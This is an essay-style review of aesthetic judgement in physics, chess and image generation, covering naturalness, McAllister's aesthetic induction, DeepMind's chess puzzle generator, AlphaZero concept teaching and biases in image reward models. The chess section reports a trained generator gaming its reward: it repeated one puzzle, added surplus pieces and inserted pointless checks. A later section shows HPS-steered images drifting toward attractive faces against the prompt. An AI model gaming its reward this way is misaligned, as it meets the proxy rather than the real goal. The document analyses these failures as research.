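Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist, made the broader case against naturalness in *Lost in Math* (2018), arguing that physicists had mistaken an aesthetic preference for a scientific argument. Calling a cancellation improbable requires a probability distribution over the parameters, which no one can observe with only one universe to measure. The square of the Higgs mass is about 10⁻³⁴ times the square of the Planck mass. If every value of this ratio between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the chance of a ratio this small or smaller is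 about 10⁻³⁴. If every power of ten between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 1 is equally probable, the chance is 15%.

Defenders reply that the reasoning has worked before. In 2008 Giudice cited the masses of the electron and the pions, and the charm quark. In the first two cases, new particles appear at about the energy where the older theory would have needed a fine-tuned cancellation. Only the charm quark was a prediction, since the other two explanations came after the discoveries. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated its mass in 1974 from a tiny measured difference between two kaons, and experimenters found it later that year at roughly the predicted value. A similar argument fails conspicuously for the energy of empty space, which is vastly smaller than the argument suggests, and no one has found the new physics that should account for it.

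James Wells, another physicist, asked in 2018 what would follow from rejecting all non-empirical judgements of plausibility. Suppose that experiments exclude 99% of a theory's possible parameter values. Most physicists would consider the theory less plausible, but that conclusion assumes some view of how probable the excluded values were. A strict sceptic would have to say that the theory is as plausible as before, as long as a single value survives. Wells's argument is a good reply to such a sceptic, but it does not justify the particular judgement that a Δ above 10 is implausible, which is the one the LHC results bear on most directly. In 2017 Giudice himself wrote of a "post-naturalness era".

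### McAllister's aesthetic induction

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposed a theory of how such preferences arise and why they fail. He argued that scientists come to see the features of successful theories as beautiful, a process he called aesthetic induction. For example, a community notices that successful theories tend to have a certain kind of symmetry, or to describe mechanisms that people can picture. It gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to the success of the theories that had it, and uses these weights to judge new theories.

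On this account, some scientists in a revolution keep the old aesthetic standards, while others abandon them for a theory that fits the evidence but strikes most people as ugly. If the new theory keeps succeeding, later generations find it beautiful. McAllister therefore considered Copernicus a conservative. Copernicus wanted planets to move uniformly around the centres of their circles, as ancient astronomers had required, and objected that Ptolemy had broken this rule. Kepler made the aesthetic break by replacing the circles with ellipses. McAllister also regarded quantum theory as a revolution but relativity as a continuation of classical taste.

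In a simple invented version, each feature has a weight that moves a tenth of the way towards 1 when a theory with that feature succeeds, and a tenth of the way towards 0 when one fails. Suppose that picturable mechanisms start with a weight of 0.8 and abstract mathematics with 0.2. Abstract theories then begin to succeed, each time as a picturable rival fails. The community will prefer picturable theories until the fifth such result, whereas a program with fixed weights would always prefer them. If the weights moved a third of the way each time, the preference would reverse after two results, but two unlucky experiments could then also overturn a good standard.

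Cain Todd argued in 2008 that McAllister had not shown these judgements to be aesthetic. A physicist who calls a theory elegant because similar theories have worked may only be expressing confidence that it is true. This objection matters little for a program, which would need to update the weights either way.

Theo Kuipers (2002) largely accepted McAllister's findings but connected them with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after repeated encounters. Scientists study successful theories more often than failed ones, so familiarity and success would usually produce the same tastes. The tastes could differ when a theory is fashionable for decades without experimental support, as supersymmetry was. If familiarity rather than success shapes taste, physicists could have come to find supersymmetry beautiful without any experimental success, and their taste would be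 poor evidence of truth.

Some preferences also seem too stable for McAllister's account. Astronomers and physicists have praised simplicity and symmetry since antiquity, through many changes of theory. McAllister can answer that the words have stayed the same while the features they refer to have changed, from circular orbits to symmetries of equations. This is plausible, but it makes his account harder to test, because a historian who describes the features narrowly enough can always find a change. His evidence consists of historical cases, and no one has measured the weights he describes.

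If he is even roughly right, any fixed statement of elegance will go out of date, as Boden said of other values. A programmer could re-estimate the weights from recent successes, just as one could re-estimate the priors for equations from newer publications. But the program can only weight features that are on its list. A list from 1900 would not have included gauge symmetry, which physicists now prize in theories of forces, so no later success could have raised its weight.

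## Beauty and new ideas in chess

A chess player can admire a move because it wins or because it is beautiful. A program can judge winning more easily than beauty, because the rules of chess are exact and a chess engine, a program that plays chess and evaluates positions, can usually identify the winning move. Beauty is less definite, although people have composed chess problems since the ninth century and some tournaments award prizes for brilliant games. Players tend to admire sacrifices, moves that seem to violate good practice, and solutions in which every piece has a purpose. This list resembles Kuhn's values for theories, but a programmer can define at least some of its items in terms of pieces and squares.

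### Iqbal's seventeen elements

The computer scientist Azlan Iqbal turned such a list into an evaluation function. His program, Chesthetica, calculates an aesthetic score from 17 terms based on the chess literature. Some represent general principles, such as sacrifice, paradox and economy. Others detect particular tactics, such as a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, or zugzwang, where every available move harms a player who would be safe if she could skip her turn. The encoding is explicit, so a player who thinks the program gives pins too much weight can find the term and change it.

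*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Iqbal and his co-authors showed in 2012 that the score agreed with experts' aesthetic judgements. Iqbal's team compared composed studies with sequences from games. People generally find compositions more beautiful than ordinary play, so a score could do well on this comparison just by detecting the habits of composers. It would be harder to tell a good composition from a mediocre one. Iqbal also found that positions that took an engine longer to solve did not score higher for beauty.

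Chesthetica also composes problems, mostly ones in which the solver must force checkmate in a set number of moves. It generates realistic positions first and only then uses the score to select from them, which limits the danger of over-optimisation that comes with searching for high scores. Iqbal later proposed seven steps for improving a finished problem while keeping the core of its solution. They include removing pieces, replacing White's pieces with weaker ones and Black's with stronger ones, and looking for a shorter mate. Removing pieces and weakening White's both apply the principle of economy, since a mate with a knight is more elegant than the same mate with a queen.

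### A formula for surprise

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took the riskier approach of training a program to raise its score. They wanted puzzles that were counter-intuitive, new and beautiful, and had only one solution. They wrote formulas for each of these qualities except beauty, which they left out of the reward and checked afterwards.

Their program learned from about 4.4 million puzzles on Lichess, a free chess website that extracts them from its users' games. It generates a position one symbol at a time, much as a language model writes text. The team then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which assigns a reward to each position the program generates and makes positions like those with higher rewards more probable.

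The test for a single solution uses Stockfish, a strong open-source engine. If w(a) is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after the best move a, and w(b) is its estimate after the next best move b, the solution is unique if

w(a) − w(b) ≥ 0.5

A position with estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 passes, but one with 0.9 and 0.6 fails because someone who chose the other move could fairly claim to have solved the puzzle too. The program repeats the test at the solver's later turns, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, but only the first move has to pass. If the main line leads to checkmate within 15 moves, no other line may do so. The strictness of the test is a choice, and Lichess uses 0.7 instead of 0.5.

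Feng and colleagues measured counter-intuitiveness by comparing shallow and deep searches by a chess engine. A search only a few moves ahead stands in for a player's intuition, and a much deeper search stands in for the truth. The table shows an invented position in which the winning move is a rook sacrifice.

| Search depth | Engine's preferred move | Estimated chance of winning after the sacrifice |
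|---|---|---|
| 4 | Retreat the rook | 10% |
| 8 | Retreat the rook | 20% |
| 12 | Sacrifice the rook | 75% |
| 20 | Sacrifice the rook | 95% |

The most direct measure is the gap between the shallowest and deepest estimates, which is 85 percentage points here. Another is the critical depth, where the engine first ranks its final choice as the best move, which is 12 here.

To choose among such measures, the team collected 39 positions that they considered counter-intuitive in an appealing way and 45 that they did not, drawn from chess books, Lichess and their own early results. They used these examples to set the weights, then tested the measures on another 21 positive and 20 negative examples. A good measure should rank the positive examples first, so the team scored each ranking by average precision. At each positive example, they calculated the share of positives among the examples ranked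 up to and including it, then averaged these shares. If the positives in a short list are first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A random ordering of the test set would average about 0.55.

| Measure | Average precision on the test set |
|---|---|
| Unique solution | 0.38 |
| Gap between shallow and deep estimates | 0.32 |
| Critical depth | 0.74 |

The gap is the most obvious way to write the idea as a formula, and it did worse than chance. Critical depth did much better, so the team made it the main part of their score:

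score = 0.8 × critical depth − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

The pieces have their usual values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. The second term slightly lowers the score of a solution that begins with a capture, but critical depth did about as well without it. The figure of 0.74 probably overstates slightly how well the formula works, because the team also used the test set to choose it over a close rival.

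The score is explicit, but the team chose critical depth over the gap based on a small set of positions they had sorted by hand. This set cannot show whether players in general would like the puzzles. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty but only 0.02 with popularity, which is based on users' votes. This fits Iqbal's finding that difficulty does not add to beauty, although experts may value surprise more than the average user does.

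### What the reward left out

A position earned a reward of 1 if it passed the thresholds for both uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, 0 if it was legal but missed either threshold, and −2 if it was illegal. In the first experiments, the average reward rose to nearly 1 after several hundred steps of training, because the program had found one puzzle that passed and was repeating it almost every time. With further training, it produced mostly illegal positions.

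This over-optimisation happened because the formula scored each position separately, so a thousandth copy got the same score as the original. Each time the team fixed a problem, they found something else they had not thought to write down.

| What the program produced | How it earned a reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle repeated | Copies counted in full | Reward only positions that differ from earlier ones |
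| Crowded, chaotic boards | The team had added a bonus for unpredictable output to stop the repetition | Penalise departures from Lichess puzzles |
| One solution with irrelevant pieces rearranged | The test for difference compared only the boards | Compare the solutions too |
| Surplus pieces, such as three black knights | Extra pieces raised both the reward and the measure of variety | Give no reward if any piece is more numerous than at the start of a game |
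| Pointless checks for the defender | They made the solution harder for the engine to find | No specific rule |

The final filter required a new position to differ from stored ones by at least six edits, or roughly six pieces, and to have a different first move. The program also had to rate the position as sufficiently unpredictable. The limit on pieces reduced the share of positions with surplus pieces from more than 30% to about 5%.

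The pointless checks are the clearest case of a proxy failing. Critical depth was the proxy for surprise, but anything that delays the engine raises it. If the defender can give several checks before losing, the engine has to search further to find the win, but to a human solver the checks are tedious rather than surprising. The team's reviewers noticed this fault in some of the highest-scoring positions. They also disliked very long mates and solutions that needed only brute calculation.

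The penalty for departing from Lichess puzzles works differently from the other remedies. Let q(x) be the probability that the program gave to the next symbol x after learning from Lichess, and p(x) the probability that it gives now. The penalty for that symbol is

penalty = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum covers all the symbols that could come next. Suppose that the original program gave a black knight a 1% chance of appearing on some square. If training raises this to 2%, and the other symbols keep their relative proportions, the penalty is about 0.004. If training raises it to 50%, the penalty is about 1.6.

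The original program had learned which arrangements of pieces are common from positions in games between people, and the penalty kept the new program fairly close to them. The formula therefore didn't need to define a natural position. As in a preference model, the values implicit in these human games are part of the evaluation function (E). The team also added about 100,000 Lichess puzzles that passed both tests to the training.

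Three traditional patterns of checkmate disappeared from the trained program's output because none of their examples in the Lichess data passed the threshold for counter-intuitiveness. In a separate experiment, the team evolved positions by random changes, without requiring them to be realistic. They found many of the results interesting but unlike anything from a real game. The choice of whether to require realism resembles the choice between Latham's cautious mutations and Sims's radical ones.

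After all these repairs, 2.5% of the program's positions passed both tests, up from 0.22% before reinforcement learning. The rate among Lichess puzzles is 2.1%, but Lichess has already filtered them for unique solutions, which only about 20% of the program's positions have. Among positions with a unique solution, roughly one in eight of the program's is counter-intuitive, compared with about one in 45 on Lichess. Training made the program much better at passing the tests, but people still had to judge whether the puzzles were any good.

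### Looking for beauty afterwards

The team wrote detectors for more than forty aesthetic themes from chess books and Lichess. Each is a short program that checks whether a theme is present in a position and its solution. One theme is the attacking withdrawal, in which a piece retreats to strengthen an attack.

The first version of this detector accepted a rook's retreat that only defended against checkmate. After the team excluded such cases, it accepted a bishop that retreated to avoid capture. They excluded those too, and were left with a knight's retreat that met every condition but had little to do with the point of the puzzle. They could not find a rule for deciding whether a theme is central to a puzzle. One would expect this from Sibley's argument about words such as "graceful".

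Most themes were about as common in the trained program's puzzles as in the Lichess data, and Feng and colleagues conclude that training preserved the puzzles' aesthetic qualities. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the penalty kept the program close to the Lichess data, so similar themes were to be expected. The detector also cannot identify trivial examples of a theme as trivial, so finding a theme does not show that a puzzle is beautiful.

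Ratings by people are better evidence. Eight players with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, well above average, rated 40 puzzles from 0 to 3. Ten puzzles came from each of four sources, with the same mixture of seven themes in each set.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Booklet of generated puzzles, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
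| Trained program, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The booklet scored higher than the books on three of these qualities. Its lead for creativity is too small to mean much with eight raters, but its lead for fun is larger. To make the booklet, the team generated about 4 million positions with several methods, ranked them by reward, and had strong players review the top 50 for each theme. The puzzles that the formula chose without this review scored below the books on every quality in the table. As with Cope and EMI, the successful system therefore included people who supplied part of E.

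The comparison with Lichess is a fairer test of the program, because in both cases the formula chose the puzzles from a million candidates. The program's puzzles scored 0.4 points higher for creativity and nearly 0.5 higher for fun. They also scored lowest of all for realism, so the penalty had not entirely removed the program's tendency towards odd positions. Another limitation of the comparison with books is that all the book puzzles had to pass the team's tests, which excluded any composition that experts admire but an engine solves quickly.

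The team also sent the booklet to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and to Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, who are grandmasters, the highest title for players. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero et al., 2025) collects their comments. All three praised one puzzle, in which White gives check with a rook and leaves both rooks open to capture. White then moves the queen the length of the board into a corner, which lets Black take the second rook. From the corner, the queen guards against Black's checks and prepares an attack that Black cannot stop. Levitt pointed out that long queen moves like this are harder to see than normal ones, and Sadler liked the geometry.

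Apart from this puzzle, the specialists chose different favourites. Avni wanted a surprising first move and a clever continuation, in a puzzle that was challenging but not frustrating. Sadler preferred natural positions, and lost interest when a complicated series of sacrifices won only a pawn. He singled out a puzzle that combines a smothered mate, in which a king's own pieces block its escape, with the promotion of a pawn to a knight instead of a queen. He did not think he had seen the two together before. The pairing is a good example of what Boden called combinational creativity.

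The specialists also found some positions trivial and others unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Levitt judged the endgame compositions "not yet at a prize-winning level", though he thought they had the potential to be. The overall verdict was favourable but less independent than it looks. The team had taken themes and hand-picked examples from books by Avni and by Levitt and a co-author, so Avni and Levitt were partly judging how well a program had applied their own published taste. Sadler's approval is more independent, although he too saw only puzzles that people had already selected.

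### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The puzzle generator depends on what players already find surprising or beautiful. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had still learned to represent many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

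AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. When AlphaZero searches for a move, it compares possible continuations and rejects most of them. For a continuation it chose and one it rejected, the team looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, that satisfies

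v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every step t

A concept in this sense is something that AlphaZero's plan has at least as much of as the alternative at every step. If the plan works by avoiding something, it has at most as much of that thing as the alternative.

This method produces many useless candidates, so the team applied two filters. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns worked better. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original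 candidates. A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but a person may still have thought of it before.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

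| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square that the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles based on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

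All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is modest. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If studying had no effect and any change were equally likely to be up or down, the chance that at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements is about 5%. The study also had no comparison group that studied other positions by AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, though they consider this less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas.

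Even the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. They described one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warned that such labels oversimplify. The weights in v are exact, but no one can read them as a principle of chess, so the encoding is implicit. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as a music student can learn Bach's style from his chorales.

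Boden ended her 1998 paper by saying that the ultimate vindication of AI creativity would be a program that produced new ideas which at first perplexed or even repelled people, and then persuaded them that the ideas were valuable. She thought this was a very long way off. AlphaZero meets part of the description. Strong players missed its ideas and called some of them "not natural", but found more of them after studying its lines of play. The lesson consisted only of those lines, but researchers had to extract the concepts and choose the examples, so AlphaZero did not persuade the players on its own.

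The harder part of Boden's test is judging value, but chess makes this easy. The grandmasters already agreed that a good move improves the chance of winning, and they could examine AlphaZero's continuations to see why a strange move worked. In Wiggins's terms, R and E stayed the same, and only the grandmasters' method of search (T) changed. As with Kekulé's ring, people could use an existing standard to show that the strange idea was good. There may be no such standard for a new style of painting, because people who dislike it may also reject the values its defenders use to call it good.

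Whether a move wins does not show whether it is beautiful. Nearly all the solutions in DeepMind's booklet are sound, yet the three specialists disagreed about which were best. If McAllister's theory is right, players may come to admire AlphaZero's manoeuvres if such moves keep succeeding. One grandmaster called an AlphaZero plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", but he may only have been praising a strong move he had missed. The study did not test whether the grandmasters' sense of beauty had changed.

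## Taste in images learned from human ratings

DeepMind's chess team could use an engine to check whether a puzzle had a single solution, but pictures have no equivalent test, and Sibley gave reasons to doubt that anyone could list the features that make a picture graceful. Developers of image generators have mostly given up on such lists and instead use models trained on people's ratings or choices. Such a model's scores depend on who answered and what the developers asked them.

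### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to build open datasets for machine learning. Its LAION-5B dataset links 5.86 billion images on the web to their captions. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a program that picks out the better-looking images in three steps.

1. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, z₁ to z₇₆₈. Images that would suit similar captions get similar lists.
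2. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈ + b. Training sets the weights so that the scores come close to the ratings people gave when asked how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10.
3. Whoever is building a dataset chooses a threshold and discards every image that scores below it.

LAION-5B has 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million of them score 5 or more on the predictor, and the Stable Diffusion team trained the first version of its image generator on these. Only 625,000, or one in 3,800, score 6.5 or more. Researchers have also used the predictor to judge generated images.

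Schuhmann also tried more elaborate networks, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. He chose the simple weighted sum because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest. The predictor therefore reflects his taste as well as the raters', and it encodes both implicitly, as AlphaZero does with its concepts.

In 2026 Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three sources.

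| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest website, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Fifty people gave 87% of the ratings in the second dataset, and according to its documentation, the participants were largely Western and their taste leans towards fantasy and technology. The two sets of ratings also measure different things, since the enthusiasts rated how much they liked a picture, while the photographers voted on entries to themed contests. Entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower votes, so the predictor may have learned, in part, to favour cheerful subjects. AVA includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the entries voters disagreed about most tended to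 be unconventional. The predictor was trained only on the averages, which hide this disagreement.

### Whose pictures score highest

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western painting. They focused on images that scored 6.5 or more, a threshold researchers often use to select high-quality images. Only 177 of the museum's images reached it. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Of the 177, 55 were by two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige.

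| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

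Taylor and colleagues describe this pattern as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western tastes. The table suggests a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, which is that the predictor seems to give lower scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost exactly the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which Western taste has long revered, scored lowest of all. Taylor and colleagues mention this possibility themselves, and comparing only paintings from each culture would help to separate the two explanations. The effect on filtered training data is similar either way, because a culture whose best-known art is three-dimensional loses most of that art.

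Stable Diffusion used a lower threshold of 5. Only four of the museum's 19 departments have a median score above 5, so roughly half or more of the images in each of the other 15 would have failed. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images rather than museum photographs, so the share of images actually removed may have been quite different.

The predictor's preference for certain styles is clearer on WikiArt, which consists mainly of two-dimensional works by Western artists. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that score 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 did, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. The predictor may well have learned this preference from a photography contest, which supplied about 60% of the rated images.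 Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, found that the same predictor strongly preferred oil paintings, and trained a replacement to use in their own work.

In LAION's own data, captions that mention women appear among the top-scoring images more often than chance would predict, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people appear less often. This is evidence about which images a filter keeps, but it doesn't show that the predictor would score the same photograph differently if it had a man in it, because captions that mention women may accompany different kinds of photograph.

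### How HPSv3 learns and steers

Later models compare pictures instead of scoring each one alone, and they take the written request into account. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues assembled 1.17 million choices, each between two images for the same request. Some came from users of the image generator Midjourney. For most of the rest, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. These annotators first had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The team trained the model only on pairs where its measure of agreement between annotators exceeded 95%.

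HPSv3 feeds the image and the request into Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text, and converts the output into an average score and a spread. It predicts which of two images people will choose with the formula used in other preference models, but averages the prediction over the scores each image might have. If two images have average scores of 2 and 1, giving both scores a standard deviation of 2 lowers the predicted chance that people choose the first from 73% to about 62%. The spread makes the model less confident about pairs that are hard to judge, but it cannot represent two groups of people with opposite tastes.

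A developer can train a generator to raise such a score, or leave the generator unchanged and search its output. Ma and colleagues searched the output of four generators. Each generator draws several pictures for a request, and the program picks the generator whose pictures score highest on average. That generator draws a new batch. The program then adds random noise to the best picture and has the generator redraw it from the noisy version. After four rounds, the program keeps the highest-scoring picture overall.

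HPSv3 predicts average preferences well. It agreed with people on 76.9% of the pairs in its test set, compared with 59.9% for the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. When Ma and colleagues ranked a set of image generators by HPSv3 score, the ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking. Someone can therefore get a good answer about which generator the public will like better without paying for a new survey.

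### Requests for unbeautiful pictures

Some people want a picture that most others would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that aligning image models with one universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. They had a language model alter 300 ordinary image captions, adding to each two to four qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Several generators then drew each scene from both the ordinary caption and the altered one. Given the altered caption, a reward model that follows the request should give the higher score to the picture that fits that caption better. A large multimodal model judged which picture fitted better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's.

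HPSv3 chose correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table lists the results for six reward models alongside their accuracy on Ma and colleagues' test set.

| Reward model | Agrees with people's choices | Picks the picture that fits the altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 76.2% |
| HPS, first version | 63.8% | 83.5% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 70.6% |
| HPS, second version | 65.3% | 56.5% |
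| PickScore | 65.6% | 85.1% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 38.1% |

(The two teams tested slightly different releases of the second version of HPS.) Across the three versions of HPS, the better a model predicted average taste, the worse it did on the unusual requests. A model trained on preferences need not fail this badly, since PickScore was also trained on them and did better. One likely cause of the failures is that Ma and colleagues told their annotators to weigh detail, artistry and beauty, and not to consider only how well a picture matched the text. A model trained on such choices will sometimes score a more beautiful picture above one that better matches the request.

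CLIP and BLIP, which only match images with text and were the starting points for several reward models, scored 91% and 97%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reward models fail because they were trained on preferences, not because they can't understand the captions. Two features of the test weaken this conclusion a little. The unbeautiful picture was the right answer in the great majority of pairs, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would also have done well. The researchers also didn't test Qwen2-VL, which HPSv3 started from. Their test of emotions is more convincing. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. When the caption described an angry face, BLIP preferred the angry version 96% of the time and HPSv3 only 19%.

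Generators trained on these scores have the same fault. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux that its developers trained to get high scores from the second version of HPS and from CLIP, which scored how well the picture matched the text. In about 64% of cases, the picture it generated from the altered caption fitted that caption no better than the picture from the ordinary one.

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 real paintings. The average was 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. The researchers then compared each of 2,928 contest photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure with a clean generated picture of the same subject. Even when the caption specified the blur or grain, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The clean pictures were also the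 generated ones, so part of this gap may come from their generated look rather than their cleanness.

Guo and colleagues accept that a commercial image generator may cater to most of its users by default, and object only when it overrides an explicit request. They point to Google's Nano Banana, which draws both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well. This suggests that a generator can honor unusual requests without serving the majority any worse. They call current practice "aesthetic authoritarianism," which goes further than the evidence, because someone who wants an ugly picture can use a different generator. The phrase would fit better if nearly every generator learned from the same few reward models.

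### Attractive faces

A reward model can also learn a preference that its annotators did not know they were expressing. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The instructions said that a program had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Technical quality should matter little when comparing two real photographs, yet participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other. This held even when the instructions asked about fidelity and quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

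The team used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They first matched generated faces with an average attractiveness of 68 out of 100 against real faces averaging 34. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. In a second simulation, the real faces were more attractive, averaging 64 to the generated faces' 54, and they finished 12 points ahead. A company could therefore climb such a leaderboard by making its generator's faces more attractive instead of improving its pictures.

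The team then edited one feature at a time in 100 portraits and measured how each reward model's score changed. The table gives the correlation between the score and the strength of an edit that made the face more attractive.

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPS, second version | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For the first four models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any of the other 39 features did. The correlation was weakest for ImageReward, which may be because its annotators were told to judge the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. On real photographs the correlation for HPSv3 was 0.35, so differences in attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in its scores. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor's scores did not particularly favor attractive faces, but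 they tended to rise when an edit added earrings and fall when one added a moustache, which gives some support to the audit's finding about women.

The HPS score's mild bias toward attractive faces when ranking images became large when the score was used to steer a generator. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the random noise it starts from, in 20 steps, to raise the HPS score. A separate model rated the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 1, and its average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPS score is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but it rose as the images matched the prompt less.

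The team could remove most of the bias from a score by subtracting an amount that depends on how attractive the face is. For HPSv3 and one generator, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction explicitly encodes one thing that should not affect the score. Someone first had to suspect that attractiveness was a problem and find a way to measure it, and the measure was itself a model trained on people's labels of celebrity photographs.

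### Raters who disagree

A single score for everybody also hides differences between people. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the average ratings, accounting for about 35% of their variation, but only 0.44 with a typical individual's ratings, accounting for about 20%.

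Maerten and colleagues trained a model, PAMELA, to predict how a particular person will rate an image. Its inputs are the image, the request, details such as the rater's age and gender, and a list of numbers learned for that rater during training. For a new person, it uses 15 of their ratings to find the five known raters who liked the most similar images, then averages those raters' lists. It correctly predicted which of two images a new person would rate higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3.

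This gain is small because people agree about many pairs, and a general model already gets those right. The harder test uses only pairs on which two people disagree. A model that gives each picture one score for everybody is right about one person and wrong about the other, so it always gets 50%. PAMELA got 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. Some of the apparent disagreement is noise, since someone who rates two pictures 70 and 71 may reverse them the next day. Leaving out pairs with close ratings raised PAMELA's accuracy on the general test from 66% to nearly 80%.

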